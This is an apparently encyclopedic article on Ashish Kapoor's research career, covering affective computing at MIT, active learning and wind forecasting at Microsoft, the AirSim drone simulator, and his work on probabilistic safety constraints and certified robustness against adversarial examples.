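# Ashish Kapoor: his career from the MIT Media Lab to Microsoft Research and General Robotics

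## Education, doctoral research at MIT and first years at Microsoft, to 2009

Ashish Kapoor is a researcher in machine learning and robotics. He is chief executive of General Robotics, a robotics software company in Redmond, Washington, which he co-founded in 2023 after 17 years at Microsoft (GeekWire, *General Robotics led by Microsoft vets says its AI has cut robot setup from a month to hours*, 2026). At Microsoft he created AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones, but he started working on robots fairly late. His early research was on computers that watch a child working on a puzzle and estimate whether the child is interested, bored or close to giving up.

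### Studies and the master's thesis

Kapoor earned a Bachelor of Technology in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, in 2000 and went on to the MIT Media Lab. Rosalind Picard, a professor there, supervised his master's thesis and his doctorate. Her field, and the title of her 1997 book, is affective computing, the study of machines that recognise and respond to human emotion. Researchers in the field use sensors to measure signals such as facial movement, posture, skin conductance or the pressure of a hand on a mouse.

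Kapoor's master's thesis, *Automatic Facial Action Analysis* (2002), grew out of a Media Lab project called the learning companion, a computer tutor meant to notice when a pupil is stuck and step in at the right moment. Most earlier programs for reading faces sorted them into emotions such as joy, anger and surprise. Kapoor objected that people seldom make such full expressions in everyday life, and that confusion, boredom and frustration, the states a tutor most needs to detect, may have no standard expression. He therefore aimed to detect smaller units, taken from the Facial Action Coding System of Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, which breaks facial activity down into more than 45 separate muscle movements, such as raising the inner brow or tightening the eyelids.

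An infrared camera under the monitor picked out the pupils, and the program used their position to find the eyes and eyebrows. A statistical method then recovered the shape of these features and passed it to a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs, such as images, into categories. A separate model tracked the pupils from frame to frame to detect nods and shakes of the head. For the facial actions, Kapoor used video of children aged 8 to 11 solving mathematical puzzles. A trained expert had coded the video by hand. The program recognised individual facial actions with 67.83% accuracy, combinations of them with 61.25%, and head gestures with 78.46%. These accuracies are modest, but the children moved about, turned away and covered their faces, as they would in front of a real tutor.

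### The doctorate: learning from incomplete data

Kapoor's doctoral thesis, *Learning discriminative models with incomplete data* (2006), dealt with classifiers that have to learn from incomplete or faulty data. Sensors sometimes fail to capture data, as when a camera loses sight of a fidgeting child. People may label only a few examples, give a rough label where the task needs a fine one, or give the wrong label.

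Gaps in the data are especially awkward for a discriminative classifier, the kind Kapoor used. It learns only the boundary between categories, such as whether a child is interested or not. Because it doesn't learn what the readings normally look like, it has no model of faces from which to guess missing face data. Kapoor kept the discriminative approach and added a module for each kind of gap, all based on Gaussian process classification.

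A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty. Kapoor, Burleson and Picard (2007), in *Automatic prediction of frustration*, explain how it works as a classifier. Every example has a hidden score, and the sign of the score decides the category. Before it has any labels, the model assumes that similar examples have similar scores, with similarity defined by a formula called a kernel:

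k(a, b) = exp[ −½ · Σ (aₖ − bₖ)² / σₖ² ]

Here aₖ and bₖ are the k-th measurements of two examples. The value is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as their measurements diverge. Ruling out scores whose sign contradicts the known labels leaves a probability distribution over the score of any new example. The prediction is confident if nearly all of that distribution lies on one side of zero, and uncertain if the distribution straddles zero. The smaller the width σₖ, the more a difference in the k-th measurement matters. The program sets the widths to the values that make the known labels most probable. This suits small data sets because no examples have to be held back for tuning.

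To handle failed sensors, Kapoor used a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each sensor channel, so that if a camera fails, the model loses only that channel's prediction.

Kapoor needed a different measure of similarity for data with missing labels. If readings form two long curved bands with only a few labelled points in each, the ends of one band may be far apart in a straight line but connected by a chain of unlabelled points. Kapoor's method measures similarity along that chain, so a label spreads down its own band rather than across the gap to the other. *Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) later set out the calculation. The program builds a table K of similarities between all examples, labelled or not, forms the matrix D − K (where D holds the row totals of K), adds a small constant along the diagonal and inverts the result.

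Kapoor and John Winn worked with coarse labels in *Located Hidden Random Fields*. They started from photographs in which someone had marked the outline of an object, such as a car, but none of its parts. Their program identified parts itself, favoring those that both look distinctive and help locate the object. The position of the wheels, for example, limits where the rest of the car can be. Parts also help when half the object is hidden. Kapoor and Winn ruled out marking parts by hand because it would be very expensive.

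Handling wrong labels required the fewest new techniques. The model treats each recorded label as a possibly incorrect version of the true label. A user who knows how the mistakes arise, for instance that one annotator is careless, can build that knowledge into the model.

### Reading interest and frustration

Kapoor and Picard tested the remedy for failed sensors in *Multimodal affect recognition in learning environments* (2005). The program had to tell whether a child was interested in an educational puzzle they were solving on a computer. A camera followed the child's face, a chair with pressure-sensing mats recorded posture, and the computer supplied the state of the game. A separate Gaussian process classified the child's interest from each of these channels. A hidden switch variable represented which channel to trust at that moment. The program inferred the probability of each setting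 of the switch along with the labels, and weighted the classifications accordingly. When the camera lost the face, the program relied on posture and the state of the game.

The data comprised 136 samples from 8 children. Face data was missing from 86 of the samples, so a classifier that required complete readings would have had to discard 63% of them. The mixture was over 86% accurate. *Mixture of Gaussian Processes for Combining Multiple Modalities* (Kapoor, Ahn and Picard, 2005), an earlier version of the work, reported over 83% accuracy and found the mixture significantly better than any single channel and than other common ways of combining classifiers. The later version also beat these kinds of baseline.

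With 136 samples, three percentage points amount to about four samples, so the gap between the two versions means little. The samples are also not independent, because they came from eight children, who supplied 17 each on average, and a child who slumps when bored will probably slump again. The study is decent evidence that the mixture copes with missing channels, which was its technical purpose, but it gives only a hint of how well the program would work on another child.

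While still at MIT, Kapoor worked with Picard and Winslow Burleson on a study of frustration in 24 children aged 12 to 13. The children worked on a six-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three poles without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The screen showed an animated character watching them and, in the corner, two buttons labelled "I'm frustrated" and "I need some help". Ten children clicked the frustration button, five asked for help and nine carried on without clicking either.

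The button gave the researchers a label from the child at the time, which they thought more trustworthy than a later questionnaire or an observer's judgement. The sensors were a camera, the pressure-sensing chair, a mouse that measured the force on it and a wireless skin-conductance sensor on the hand. The program computed 14 features from their readings, averaged over 150 seconds. It learned from 23 children, made a prediction for the remaining one, and repeated this for every child.

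The program got 19 of the 24 right, or 79%. Always answering "not frustrated" would have been right for 14, or 58%, which Kapoor and colleagues use as the chance figure. A simple nearest-neighbour method got 16, and a support vector machine, the standard classifier of the time, got 17. When the researchers gave the support vector machine the feature weights that the Gaussian process had learned, it also got 19. The advantage therefore came from learning how much weight to give each signal. The most informative signals were mouth fidgeting, the speed of head movement and the balance between leaning forward and leaning back, though the fidget measure was erratic.

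Guessing with a 58% chance of success would produce 19 or more correct answers out of 24 about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. It is somewhat more likely because the researchers tried several window lengths and kept the one that worked best. The windows also came at different points in the game. For the frustrated children, the window ended at the click, which came on average 174 seconds into the game. For the others, it began at 225 seconds. Restlessness that grows or fades with time at the screen could therefore have looked like a sign of frustration. Kapoor and colleagues noted that all the frustrated examples came from one set of children and all the others from another, so the program may have picked up some other difference between the two groups. They also expected that a new setting would require new training data.

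### Microsoft Research and the choice of what to label

Kapoor moved to Microsoft Research in Redmond in 2006, the year of his doctorate. The speaker note for his talk *Learning Discriminative Models with Incomplete Data*, in Microsoft's archive, still describes him as a doctoral student in MIT's Affective Computing group. By early 2007 his papers listed the Redmond address. His first co-authors there included Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who worked on decisions under uncertainty, and Sumit Basu, whom Kapoor had thanked in his master's thesis at MIT.

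At Microsoft, Kapoor worked on active learning, in which a program selects the unlabeled examples that a person should label next. His MIT thesis had addressed a related problem, how a classifier can learn when most of its examples are unlabeled. A model that estimates its own uncertainty is useful in active learning because the program can request labels for the examples where that uncertainty is high.

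Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu wanted more than that. Mistakes differ in what they cost, and so do labels: someone who labels a voicemail has to listen to it, and a long one takes longer. They put both on one scale, in dollars, and defined the value of a label as

value(x) = (J − Jₓ) − Cₓ

where J is the expected cost of the classifier's mistakes now, Jₓ is the expected cost once the label of x is known, and Cₓ is the price of getting that label. Jₓ is the hard part, because the program must compute it before anyone has supplied the label. It supposes that x belongs to one category, updates the classifier and adds up the expected cost of mistakes; it does the same for the other category, and averages the two results by their current probabilities. The person then labels the example with the highest value. When no example has a positive value, labelling can stop, though this may be too soon, since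 the method looks only one label ahead and two labels together may be worth having where neither is alone.

The test used 207 voicemails that one person had received over eight months. The program had to tell whether the caller was personally close to the recipient, whether the call came from a mobile phone and whether it was urgent. It used the rhythm and pitch of the speech and facts such as the time of the call. Kapoor and colleagues priced labelling at one cent per second of message and each mistake at $10. They began with one labelled message per category, added 20 more and averaged the results over 20 runs.

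| Question | Accuracy, labels chosen by value | Accuracy, labels chosen at random | Total cost, by value | Total cost, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caller close? | 72.9% | 67.8% | $518.50 | $635.00 |
| Is it a mobile phone? | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632.20 | $727.60 |
| Is it urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $899.50 | $913.00 |

Choosing examples by value helped on the first two questions but made no significant difference on urgency, where the classifier did little better than chance. Urgency is arguably what a busy person would most like to know about a voicemail. The researchers suspected that their features did not separate urgent messages from the rest. If so, no choice of examples could have made the classifier accurate. In the top row of dollar figures, mistakes account for roughly $500 of the $518.50, since about 185 messages were left unlabelled and 27% of them were misclassified.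 Most of the saving in that row is therefore the same gain in accuracy expressed in dollars, and a smaller part, perhaps $20, came from spending less on labels.

Kapoor got a clearer result with images. *Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Object Categorization* (2007), which he wrote with Kristen Grauman, Raquel Urtasun and Trevor Darrell, who had been a reader of his master's thesis, used a simpler rule that ignores costs. For each unlabelled image, the Gaussian process gives an average score and a variance. The program divides the absolute value of the average by the square root of the sum of the variance and a noise term. It then selects for labelling the image with the smallest result, whose category is most in doubt. To compare images, the program uses a method Grauman and Darrell had devised, which matches small patches of one picture with patches of another at several levels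 of coarseness.

On a standard collection of 3,188 photographs of cars, faces, aeroplanes and motorcycles, active selection reached close to 90% accuracy with 20 labelled images, against about 85% when the images were chosen at random. With 120 labelled images, accuracy was 98.48% for active selection and 95.6% for random selection. On a larger collection with 101 categories of very unequal size, Kapoor and colleagues found gains for most categories after only five queries. They noted that the imbalance hurts random selection, because a random sample consists largely of the most common categories. They assumed that each picture had a single object of interest, and they kept training sets small because the computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

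In *Breaking Boundaries*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2009) extended the argument from training a classifier to using one. They combined active learning, which selects past cases to label in order to improve a model, with diagnosis, which uses a fixed model to select what to find out about the current case. When a diagnosis is uncertain, a program can then weigh another test on that case against more training data for the model.

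## AirSim and the robotics group at Microsoft, 2009 to 2023

Kapoor came to robotics through flying. In a Microsoft Research (2018) podcast, he said that aircraft had fascinated him since childhood, but that India offered few openings in aviation when he was growing up, so he studied computer science. After joining Microsoft, near Seattle's aircraft industry, he learned to fly and got his private pilot's licence in 2009. XPRIZE's profile, *Ashish Kapoor*, also lists commercial pilot and flight instructor certificates.

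He later built an aeroplane and made its first flight himself, which he described as probably the scariest thing he had ever done. He designed its electronics to run machine-learning programs. The aircraft can detect nearby traffic and receive weather data, and a planning program can use the autopilot to steer it during cruise. Kapoor considered take-off and landing the hardest parts to automate, because that is when the aircraft is close to people and other vehicles.

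### Airliners as wind sensors

In flight training Kapoor learned not to rely on the US government's wind forecasts, which covered 176 stations and drew largely on weather balloons. Kapoor, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Airplanes Aloft as a Sensor Network for Wind Forecasting*, tried to improve them with data from airliners. A plane's velocity over the ground is its velocity through the air plus the wind. Flight-tracking websites publish the velocity over the ground and the planned airspeed, but not the direction in which the nose is pointing. For each plane, this leaves one equation:

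|v − t| = a

Here v is the velocity over the ground, t is the wind, a is the airspeed, and the bars stand for the length of the vector between them. Many winds satisfy the equation for a single plane. But nearby planes meet similar winds, so data from several planes on different courses narrows the possibilities. Kapoor combined this data with the official forecasts using a Gaussian process, as he had for his classifiers.

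In June 2013 the researchers released a balloon in Washington state and predicted where it would land. The prediction based on the official forecast was off by 56.08 miles. A Gaussian process that used only the official data missed by 30.24 miles, and adding the aircraft data cut the error to 11.59 miles. More than half of the improvement came from better interpolation of data that forecasters already had, though the test used only one balloon. In a second test, on the ground speeds of airliners, nearly all of the gain appeared to come from the aircraft data. That test favoured the new model because the researchers had used the model's own wind estimates to work out which way each plane was pointing.

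The tracking website charged for every query, and Microsoft Research reported that the budget covered 100 planes at a time. Kapoor and Horvitz chose the planes whose data would most reduce the uncertainty about the wind, much as their earlier programs had chosen which voicemails to label. They put the forecasts online under the name Windflow, and Kapoor checked them on his phone before weekend flights. Microsoft has since closed the service. *Helping Reduce Environmental Impact of Aviation with Machine Learning* (Kapoor, 2020) presented the forecasts and a method for finding the fastest route through uncertain winds as a way to cut aviation's effect on the climate.

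### A glider that had to learn from little data

Kapoor then turned to aircraft that make their own decisions. His group at Microsoft Research, Aerial Informatics and Robotics, brought together roboticists, machine-learning researchers, engineers and pilots. In August 2017, Microsoft (2017) described its work on a glider that stays up by finding thermals, columns of warm rising air. The glider had a motor only so that a human pilot could take over.

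Kapoor was not the main builder. According to Microsoft's *Science mimics nature*, Andrey Kolobov ran the research and engineering, Debadeepta Dey built the module that predicted thermals, and two interns, Iain Guilliard and Sangwoo Moon, wrote core algorithms. One part of the software decided where to look for thermals, improving with each flight, and another steered the glider once it had found one.

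Kapoor contrasted the project with programs that learn to play video games, which can generate almost unlimited data by playing again. A glider can't do that. Guilliard, Rogahn and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Thermalling as a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process (Extended Version)*, point out that learning a thermal by trial and error would mean entering the same one many times from the same starting point. They had no sufficiently detailed simulator of thermals either. They therefore gave the controller a simple formula for the shape of a thermal and left it to fill in the numbers during the flight:

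w = W₀ · exp(−d² / R₀²)

The speed of the rising air, w, equals W₀ at the centre and falls with the distance d from it. R₀ sets the width. The controller starts with a rough estimate of the centre, strength and width, which it stores as a probability distribution and corrects as sensor readings come in. More than once a second, it chooses among turns at different bank angles. It can pick a turn that gains little height now but helps locate the centre, so that it can gain more height later. The "partially observable Markov decision process" in the title refers to this kind of planning, which chooses a series of actions when the true state of the world is uncertain.

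Guilliard and colleagues tested the controller on small model gliders against ArduSoar, the soaring program in a popular open-source autopilot. In each of 14 tests, two gliders, one running each program, flew at the same time in weak, windy thermals below 200 metres. Flying them together made it less likely that differences in weather explained the result. The glider with the new controller stayed up significantly longer in 11 of the tests. The controller ran on a computer with only 256 kilobytes of memory.

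Many of the team's problems in Nevada had little to do with its algorithms. A motor failed, the bungee cord used to launch the glider snapped, and dust from the road probably damaged an electronic component. On the last flight, the battery died and the glider dived towards the desert before Rick Rogahn, the safety pilot, regained control just above the ground.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a simulator

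Kapoor said his group had built AirSim because such difficulties slowed progress. With a simulator, the researchers could find many of their mistakes before taking a robot outside. Microsoft released AirSim, short for Aerial Informatics and Robotics Simulation, as open-source software in February 2017.

The other reason was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher if the action brought it closer to its goal. It becomes more likely to take actions that lead to higher reward. The consequences of an action may only appear much later, so the program usually needs a great many attempts to learn which actions were good.

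Kapoor gave the example of the video game *Pac-Man*, where a program may need hundreds of millions of frames before it plays reasonably. At 30 frames a second, 100 million frames take about 39 days of uninterrupted play. A drone would need far longer, because someone would have to recharge its battery and repair it after each crash. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time, and thousands of simulated drones can practise at once.

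This works only if the simulator resembles reality closely enough for the learned behaviour to carry over. The first version of AirSim, for example, would not have helped much with the glider, because its developers had not yet added thermals.

### How AirSim works

Shah, Dey and colleagues (2017) built AirSim as a plug-in for Unreal Engine 4, software for making video games. Gazebo, one of the most popular robot simulators at the time, could model many kinds of robot, but users had difficulty building large, realistic scenes in it. A drone that navigates by camera has to cope with trees, power lines, shadows and reflections. Unreal Engine could draw these convincingly, and its online shop sold hundreds of ready-made environments.

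A simulated flight repeats the following loop:

1. Unreal Engine draws the view from the drone's camera, and AirSim calculates what the other sensors would measure.
2. A navigation program, which the user wants to train or test, processes this data and issues a command, such as the next point to fly to.
3. The flight controller, the software that keeps a drone stable, compares the command with the sensor readings and sets the motors.
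4. AirSim calculates the forces on the drone and moves it accordingly.

The thrust of each propeller in the fourth step is

F = C · ρ · ω² · D⁴ · u

where C depends on the shape of the propeller, ρ is the density of the air, ω is the maximum speed of rotation, D is the propeller's diameter and u is the control signal. AirSim adds gravity and air resistance, then works out the drone's new position, speed and orientation. Shah and colleagues wrote their own physics engine for this so that it could run 1,000 times a second, fast enough to simulate a quickly manoeuvring drone in real time.

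AirSim's sensor models add errors on purpose, because a program trained on perfect readings might fail on real ones. The barometer drifts slowly, the gyroscope and accelerometer readings contain random noise, and GPS positions arrive about a fifth of a second late.

Users can also connect a real drone's flight controller to AirSim, which sends it simulated sensor readings and receives its motor signals. The navigation program uses the same commands in the simulator and on a physical drone, so users can move it to the drone without rewriting it.

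### How closely it matched real flight

Shah and colleagues flew a real quadcopter and a simulated copy of it with identical commands, once around a circle with a 10-metre radius and once around a square with 5-metre sides. They compared the two tracks by Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the largest gap between any point on one track and the nearest point on the other. This distance was 1.47 metres for the circle and 0.65 metres for the square.

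Shah and colleagues considered this fairly close, and for open-air flight it is, but an error of 1.47 metres would be too large for a drone flying through a doorway. The measure also ignores timing, so two drones could follow the same line at different speeds and still get a perfect score. Both patterns were simple, so the experiment shows little about how well AirSim would reproduce the sharp turns of a race.

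The sensor tests found a larger discrepancy in the accelerometer's readings during flight. Their variance was 9.46 m²/s⁴ on the real drone, more than 5,000 times the simulator's 0.00175. The likely cause was vibration from the motors, which AirSim did not model. A program that had learned to rely on its accelerometer in the simulator could therefore have had trouble on a real drone. The simulated barometer and magnetometer behaved much like the real ones, as did the accelerometer while the drone stood still.

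The 2017 version also left out most camera defects, the loss of GPS signal behind obstacles, and complex collisions and winds. Microsoft extended AirSim to cars later that year, and Microsoft Research then announced a version for Unity, another game engine. By 2021, according to *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (2021), AirSim also had weather controls and a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

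### Who made it

Some accounts call Kapoor AirSim's creator and others its co-inventor. The 2017 paper lists four authors, Shital Shah, Debadeepta Dey, Chris Lovett and Kapoor, in that order, but not who did which part. *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*, a demonstration video, credits the same four people. Microsoft lists Shah and Lovett as research engineers and Dey as a researcher. Shah had also worked on Windflow.

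Kapoor led the group and was AirSim's main public advocate. He also did some of the hands-on work, and in *Reinforcement Learning for Car Using AirSim* he demonstrated how to train a vehicle in the simulator. "Co-inventor" describes him more accurately than "creator", which leaves out three colleagues, including the AirSim paper's first author.

### Drone racing and the underground challenge

In a second podcast, Microsoft Research (2019), Kapoor described how outside researchers were using AirSim. A group at the University of Southern California simulated a savannah at night to train a program that spots poachers in aerial images, where a person may be only a few pixels high. Students and researchers at the Technion in Israel used it to train the vision system of a driverless racing car.

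Kapoor's group also organised a drone race, Game of Drones, with Stanford University and the University of Zurich for NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference. *AirSim Drone Racing Lab* (Madaan, Gyde and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which took place entirely in simulation. Drones had to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Hitting an obstacle added a time penalty, and if two drones collided, the one behind was disqualified. Of 117 registered teams, 16 appeared on the qualifying leaderboard.

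| Tier | Gate positions supplied | Opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | Exact | Yes | Dedalé |
| 2, perception | Approximate | No | Sangyun |
| 3, both | Approximate | Yes | Sangyun |

Both teams won by a wide margin. Dedalé calculated the best path through the whole course instead of using reinforcement learning. Its path could pass through any part of a gate, not just the centre, and accounted for air resistance, which matters at high speed. Sangyun trained a neural network to find the gates in the camera image and used reinforcement learning to fly through them, starting from a network it had trained in AirSim for earlier work. The runner-up in tiers 2 and 3, USRG, used the same type of gate detector with hand-written steering rules. This suggests that reinforcement learning helped, but the teams differed in other ways. Sangyun, for instance, also tuned how its drone flew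 between gates, and said this had improved its lap times considerably.

In every tier, the simulator supplied the drone's exact position and speed, which made the contest easier than a real race, where a drone has to estimate both from its sensors. Microsoft Research acknowledged that before programs could move from AirSim to the real world, they would need reliable estimates of position and speed, better models of motion blur, and the ability to handle changes in weather and lighting.

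DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams sent physical robots into tunnels to find objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. Kapoor's group supported Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon University and Oregon State University. The group built a simulated cave system several miles long, with fog, wet surfaces and hidden objects, where the team could test its software and collect training images.

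Explorer won the first scored round of the challenge, the Tunnel Circuit, which took place in August 2019 in two mines near Pittsburgh. DARPA's *Rolling, Walking, Flying, and Floating, SubT Challenge Teams Traverse the Tunnel Circuit* (2019) lists 25 points for Explorer and 11 for the runner-up, CoSTAR. A team earned a point for each object that it identified and located to within five metres. In the 2019 podcast, Kapoor and his manager, Gurdeep Pall, mistakenly spoke of Explorer as having won the whole challenge, and Kapoor wrongly placed the win in a real cave.

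Explorer lost its lead in the Urban Circuit of 2020, where it came second with 11 points, behind CoSTAR with 16, according to Caltech. It came fourth in the final in September 2021, with 17 points. DARPA (2021) lists CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 as tied on 23 points. CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize because it had reported its last object slightly earlier, according to NCCR Robotics. It had scored only 5 points in the Tunnel Circuit.

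Pall said the 2019 victory had "completely established" that training in simulation produces much better robots. The evidence for that is weak, because nobody ran Explorer's robots without the simulated training for comparison, and the team also had strong hardware and experienced roboticists. The simulator may well have helped, but no one can tell from the scores by how much.

### From research to business, and the end of AirSim

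Kapoor was a senior researcher at Microsoft at the time of Windflow and a principal researcher and research manager by May 2018. By November 2019 he and his research team had moved from Microsoft Research to Business AI, a division under corporate vice president Pall. Pall's job was to find research mature enough to become a business, and Horvitz had often talked to him about Kapoor. Kapoor said his group knew how to write papers for academics but needed people with experience building businesses.

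Pall wanted to sell tools for building autonomous systems, which sense their surroundings and decide how to act without step-by-step human instruction. He gave the example of a car factory, where a conventional robot arm always moves to the same point and misses if a car stops half an inch short, while an autonomous arm finds the right place on the car and adjusts. Companies were spending billions of dollars on self-driving cars, and Kapoor argued that nobody could afford to spend that much on every other type of robot. He wanted developers to be able to combine ready-made parts, including simulators and trained models, an idea he later pursued in his own company's platform, GRID.

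Kapoor became a partner research manager in charge of the Autonomous Systems Research Group, according to Applied Machine Learning Days' *Ashish Kapoor*. Microsoft's website lists him as general manager of the Autonomous Systems and Robotics Group.

In July 2022 Microsoft announced a commercial successor, Project AirSim, and stopped updating the original, which it planned to archive. The old code remained available, and researchers continued to use it. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drones and language models, includes AirSim among its simulators. Kapoor left Microsoft in 2023.

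## Research and public statements on safety, 2015 to 2023

A robot's perception, which turns sensor readings into estimates of what is around it, will sometimes be wrong, and a better simulator could not solve that problem. AirSim let Kapoor's group make mistakes safely, but he told Microsoft Research in 2018 that perception would never be foolproof, because the world always contains something the designers did not model. In his doctoral work on classifiers that learn from faulty sensors and labels, an error meant misjudging a child, but on a drone it can cause a crash.

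Kapoor worked on two kinds of robustness guarantee. Such a guarantee is a proof that a system behaves correctly for every disturbance up to a stated size, or with at least a stated probability. The first kind makes a robot stay farther from anything it cannot locate precisely, and the second shows that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer.

### Rules that hold with a stated probability

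*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015), which Kapoor wrote with Dorsa Sadigh, then at the University of California, Berkeley, addresses how a robot can follow safety rules when it is uncertain about its surroundings. It builds on signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. These rules combine conditions on speed or position with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a drone might have to stay below a ceiling at all times and eventually reach a landing pad. A planning program can search for a route that obeys such rules, but the ordinary version requires the ceiling's exact position, and a robot with a camera and a classifier has only an estimate.

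Sadigh and Kapoor therefore introduced probabilistic signal temporal logic, in which each basic condition must hold with high probability:

P(condition holds) > 1 − ε

Here ε is the risk the designer accepts. If ε is 0.05, the condition must hold with a probability of more than 95%. The probability comes from the robot's "belief", which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The program updates this distribution as sensor data comes in.

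This probability is hard to compute in general, but there is a convenient special case. Suppose that the condition has the form α·x < 0, where x is the robot's state, such as its position, and α is a set of uncertain numbers describing the boundary of the safe region. If α follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and covariance Σ, the condition becomes

μ·x − Φ⁻¹(ε) · ‖Σ^½ x‖ < 0

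The first term is based on the robot's position relative to the best estimate of the boundary. The second is a safety margin. Φ⁻¹(ε) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction ε of the area to its left, which is −1.645 for ε = 0.05. Subtracting this negative number makes the rule stricter, and greater uncertainty in Σ makes it stricter still.

Suppose a drone flying towards a wall estimates that the wall is 5 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If ε is 0.05, the drone must stop within 5 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 4.18 metres. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, it must stop within 3.36 metres, which is 82 centimetres sooner, even though the best estimate is the same.

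The planner plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first, takes new sensor readings, updates the belief and plans again. Rules built only from "and" and "always" keep the calculation convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a plan that is only better than similar plans. "Or", "eventually" and "until" require extra yes-or-no variables, which make the problem harder to solve.

### A ceiling, a battery and a right turn

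Sadigh and Kapoor tried the method on three simulated problems. In the first, a quadrotor had to take off, cross a short distance and land without hitting a ceiling in an unknown position. Its sensors labelled points around it as free or blocked, and a Gaussian classifier used the labels to estimate the safe region, with ε set to 0.05. The first estimate put the ceiling too high, and the first planned path went through the real ceiling. The estimate improved as the quadrotor moved, and it landed safely.

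The second quadrotor could climb above a set height only if the estimated chance that its battery would stay above a minimum charge was at least 80%. When the program treated the charge as exactly known, the drone flew up to its goal. When the charge was very uncertain, the drone stayed low, although its goal was well above that height.

In the third problem, a car had to turn right at a red light while another car approached. The program made the car turn first when it had the other car's exact speed, but wait for the other car to pass when the speed was uncertain. The designers had set ε at 0.2, so the program's distance rule allowed a risk of almost one in five, which is far too high for a real road.

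The probability also applies to each moment separately, so a rule that a drone must "always" avoid the ceiling with 95% probability does not make a whole flight 95% safe. If the errors at 20 successive steps were independent, the chance of avoiding the ceiling at all of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The true figure would usually be higher because real errors tend to be correlated. A drone that has misjudged the ceiling's position at one step has probably misjudged it at the next. But a designer who wants a whole flight to be 95% safe still has to require more than 95% at each step.

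The planner may also have been too slow for a real drone. Each calculation took less than 2 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the simulated drone's steps were only 0.03 seconds apart. The planner also assumed that "always" rules would hold beyond the end of its plan, which for the drone was 0.6 seconds ahead.

### When the belief is wrong

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the drone's estimates. A drone that calculates a 95% chance that the way is clear can satisfy the rule and still crash if that estimate is badly off. Sadigh and Kapoor point out that their quadrotor would have hit the ceiling had it kept its first estimate. They relied on new data to correct such errors, which works only if the data arrives before the drone reaches the obstacle.

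The formula can also fail when the drone's belief about a distance doesn't follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. Suppose a wall is 8 metres away with 90% probability but, because of a confusing reflection, 2 metres away with 10% probability. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread is centred at 7.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.8 metres. The formula would let the drone fly 4.44 metres, even though there is a 10% chance of a wall at 2 metres and the stated limit is 5%. Sadigh and Kapoor considered the Gaussian form adequate for most quantities with a single peak and suggested approximating the others, but in this example the approximation causes the failure.

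Controllers that rely on a probability model often perform poorly when the model is wrong. One older remedy is to plan for the worst of many alternative models, but this can make a controller far too cautious. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) considers alternatives only to the prior, the initial probability distribution, though someone must still decide how wrong the prior might be.

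Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026) improved the planning in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, which uses the same kind of Gaussian constraint but lets the robot choose where to gather information. In their simulations, the robot detours to a place where its sensors work better, without a separate instruction to explore. They prove that their program finds the best plan whenever one exists, but the proof assumes a Gaussian belief, and the planner assumes future measurements will match its predictions.

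In *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted a planner fast enough for real-time use. It tries many random variations of a plan and favours the better ones. Their safety theorem covers a controller that enforces the exact constraint, but the fast version only approximates that constraint. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do not require a model of the system, since complex robots often lack an accurate one. They turn the rules into rewards for reinforcement learning. A controller that earns the maximum reward provably satisfies the rules, but training may not produce one.

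### Adversarial examples and denoised smoothing

Kapoor's other main safety project concerned the classifier itself. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In a picture, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers had proposed many defences, but others soon broke most of them with stronger attacks.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, wanted a defence with a proof, and one that would work on classifiers already in use. Hadi Salman, Greg Yang and Kapoor were at Microsoft Research, and Mingjie Sun and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University. They built on randomized smoothing, for which Kolter and two colleagues had proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change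 to the original image can shift the votes only a little, so a large enough majority is safe. The certified radius, within which no change can alter the result, is

R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.32. With 99% and 1%, it is 0.58. Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a large neural network, so the program estimates them from the votes and allows for sampling error. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong.

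The radius measures the total change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread a total change of 0.5 evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, each value would shift by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changed every value by half the full range would measure about 17, far more than any radius in the study.

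Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the votes scatter and the radius shrinks to almost zero. The usual remedy was to retrain the classifier on noisy images, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible for someone who only rents access to a classifier over the internet. Salman and colleagues instead added a denoiser, a second neural network that removes the random noise from each copy before it reaches the classifier.

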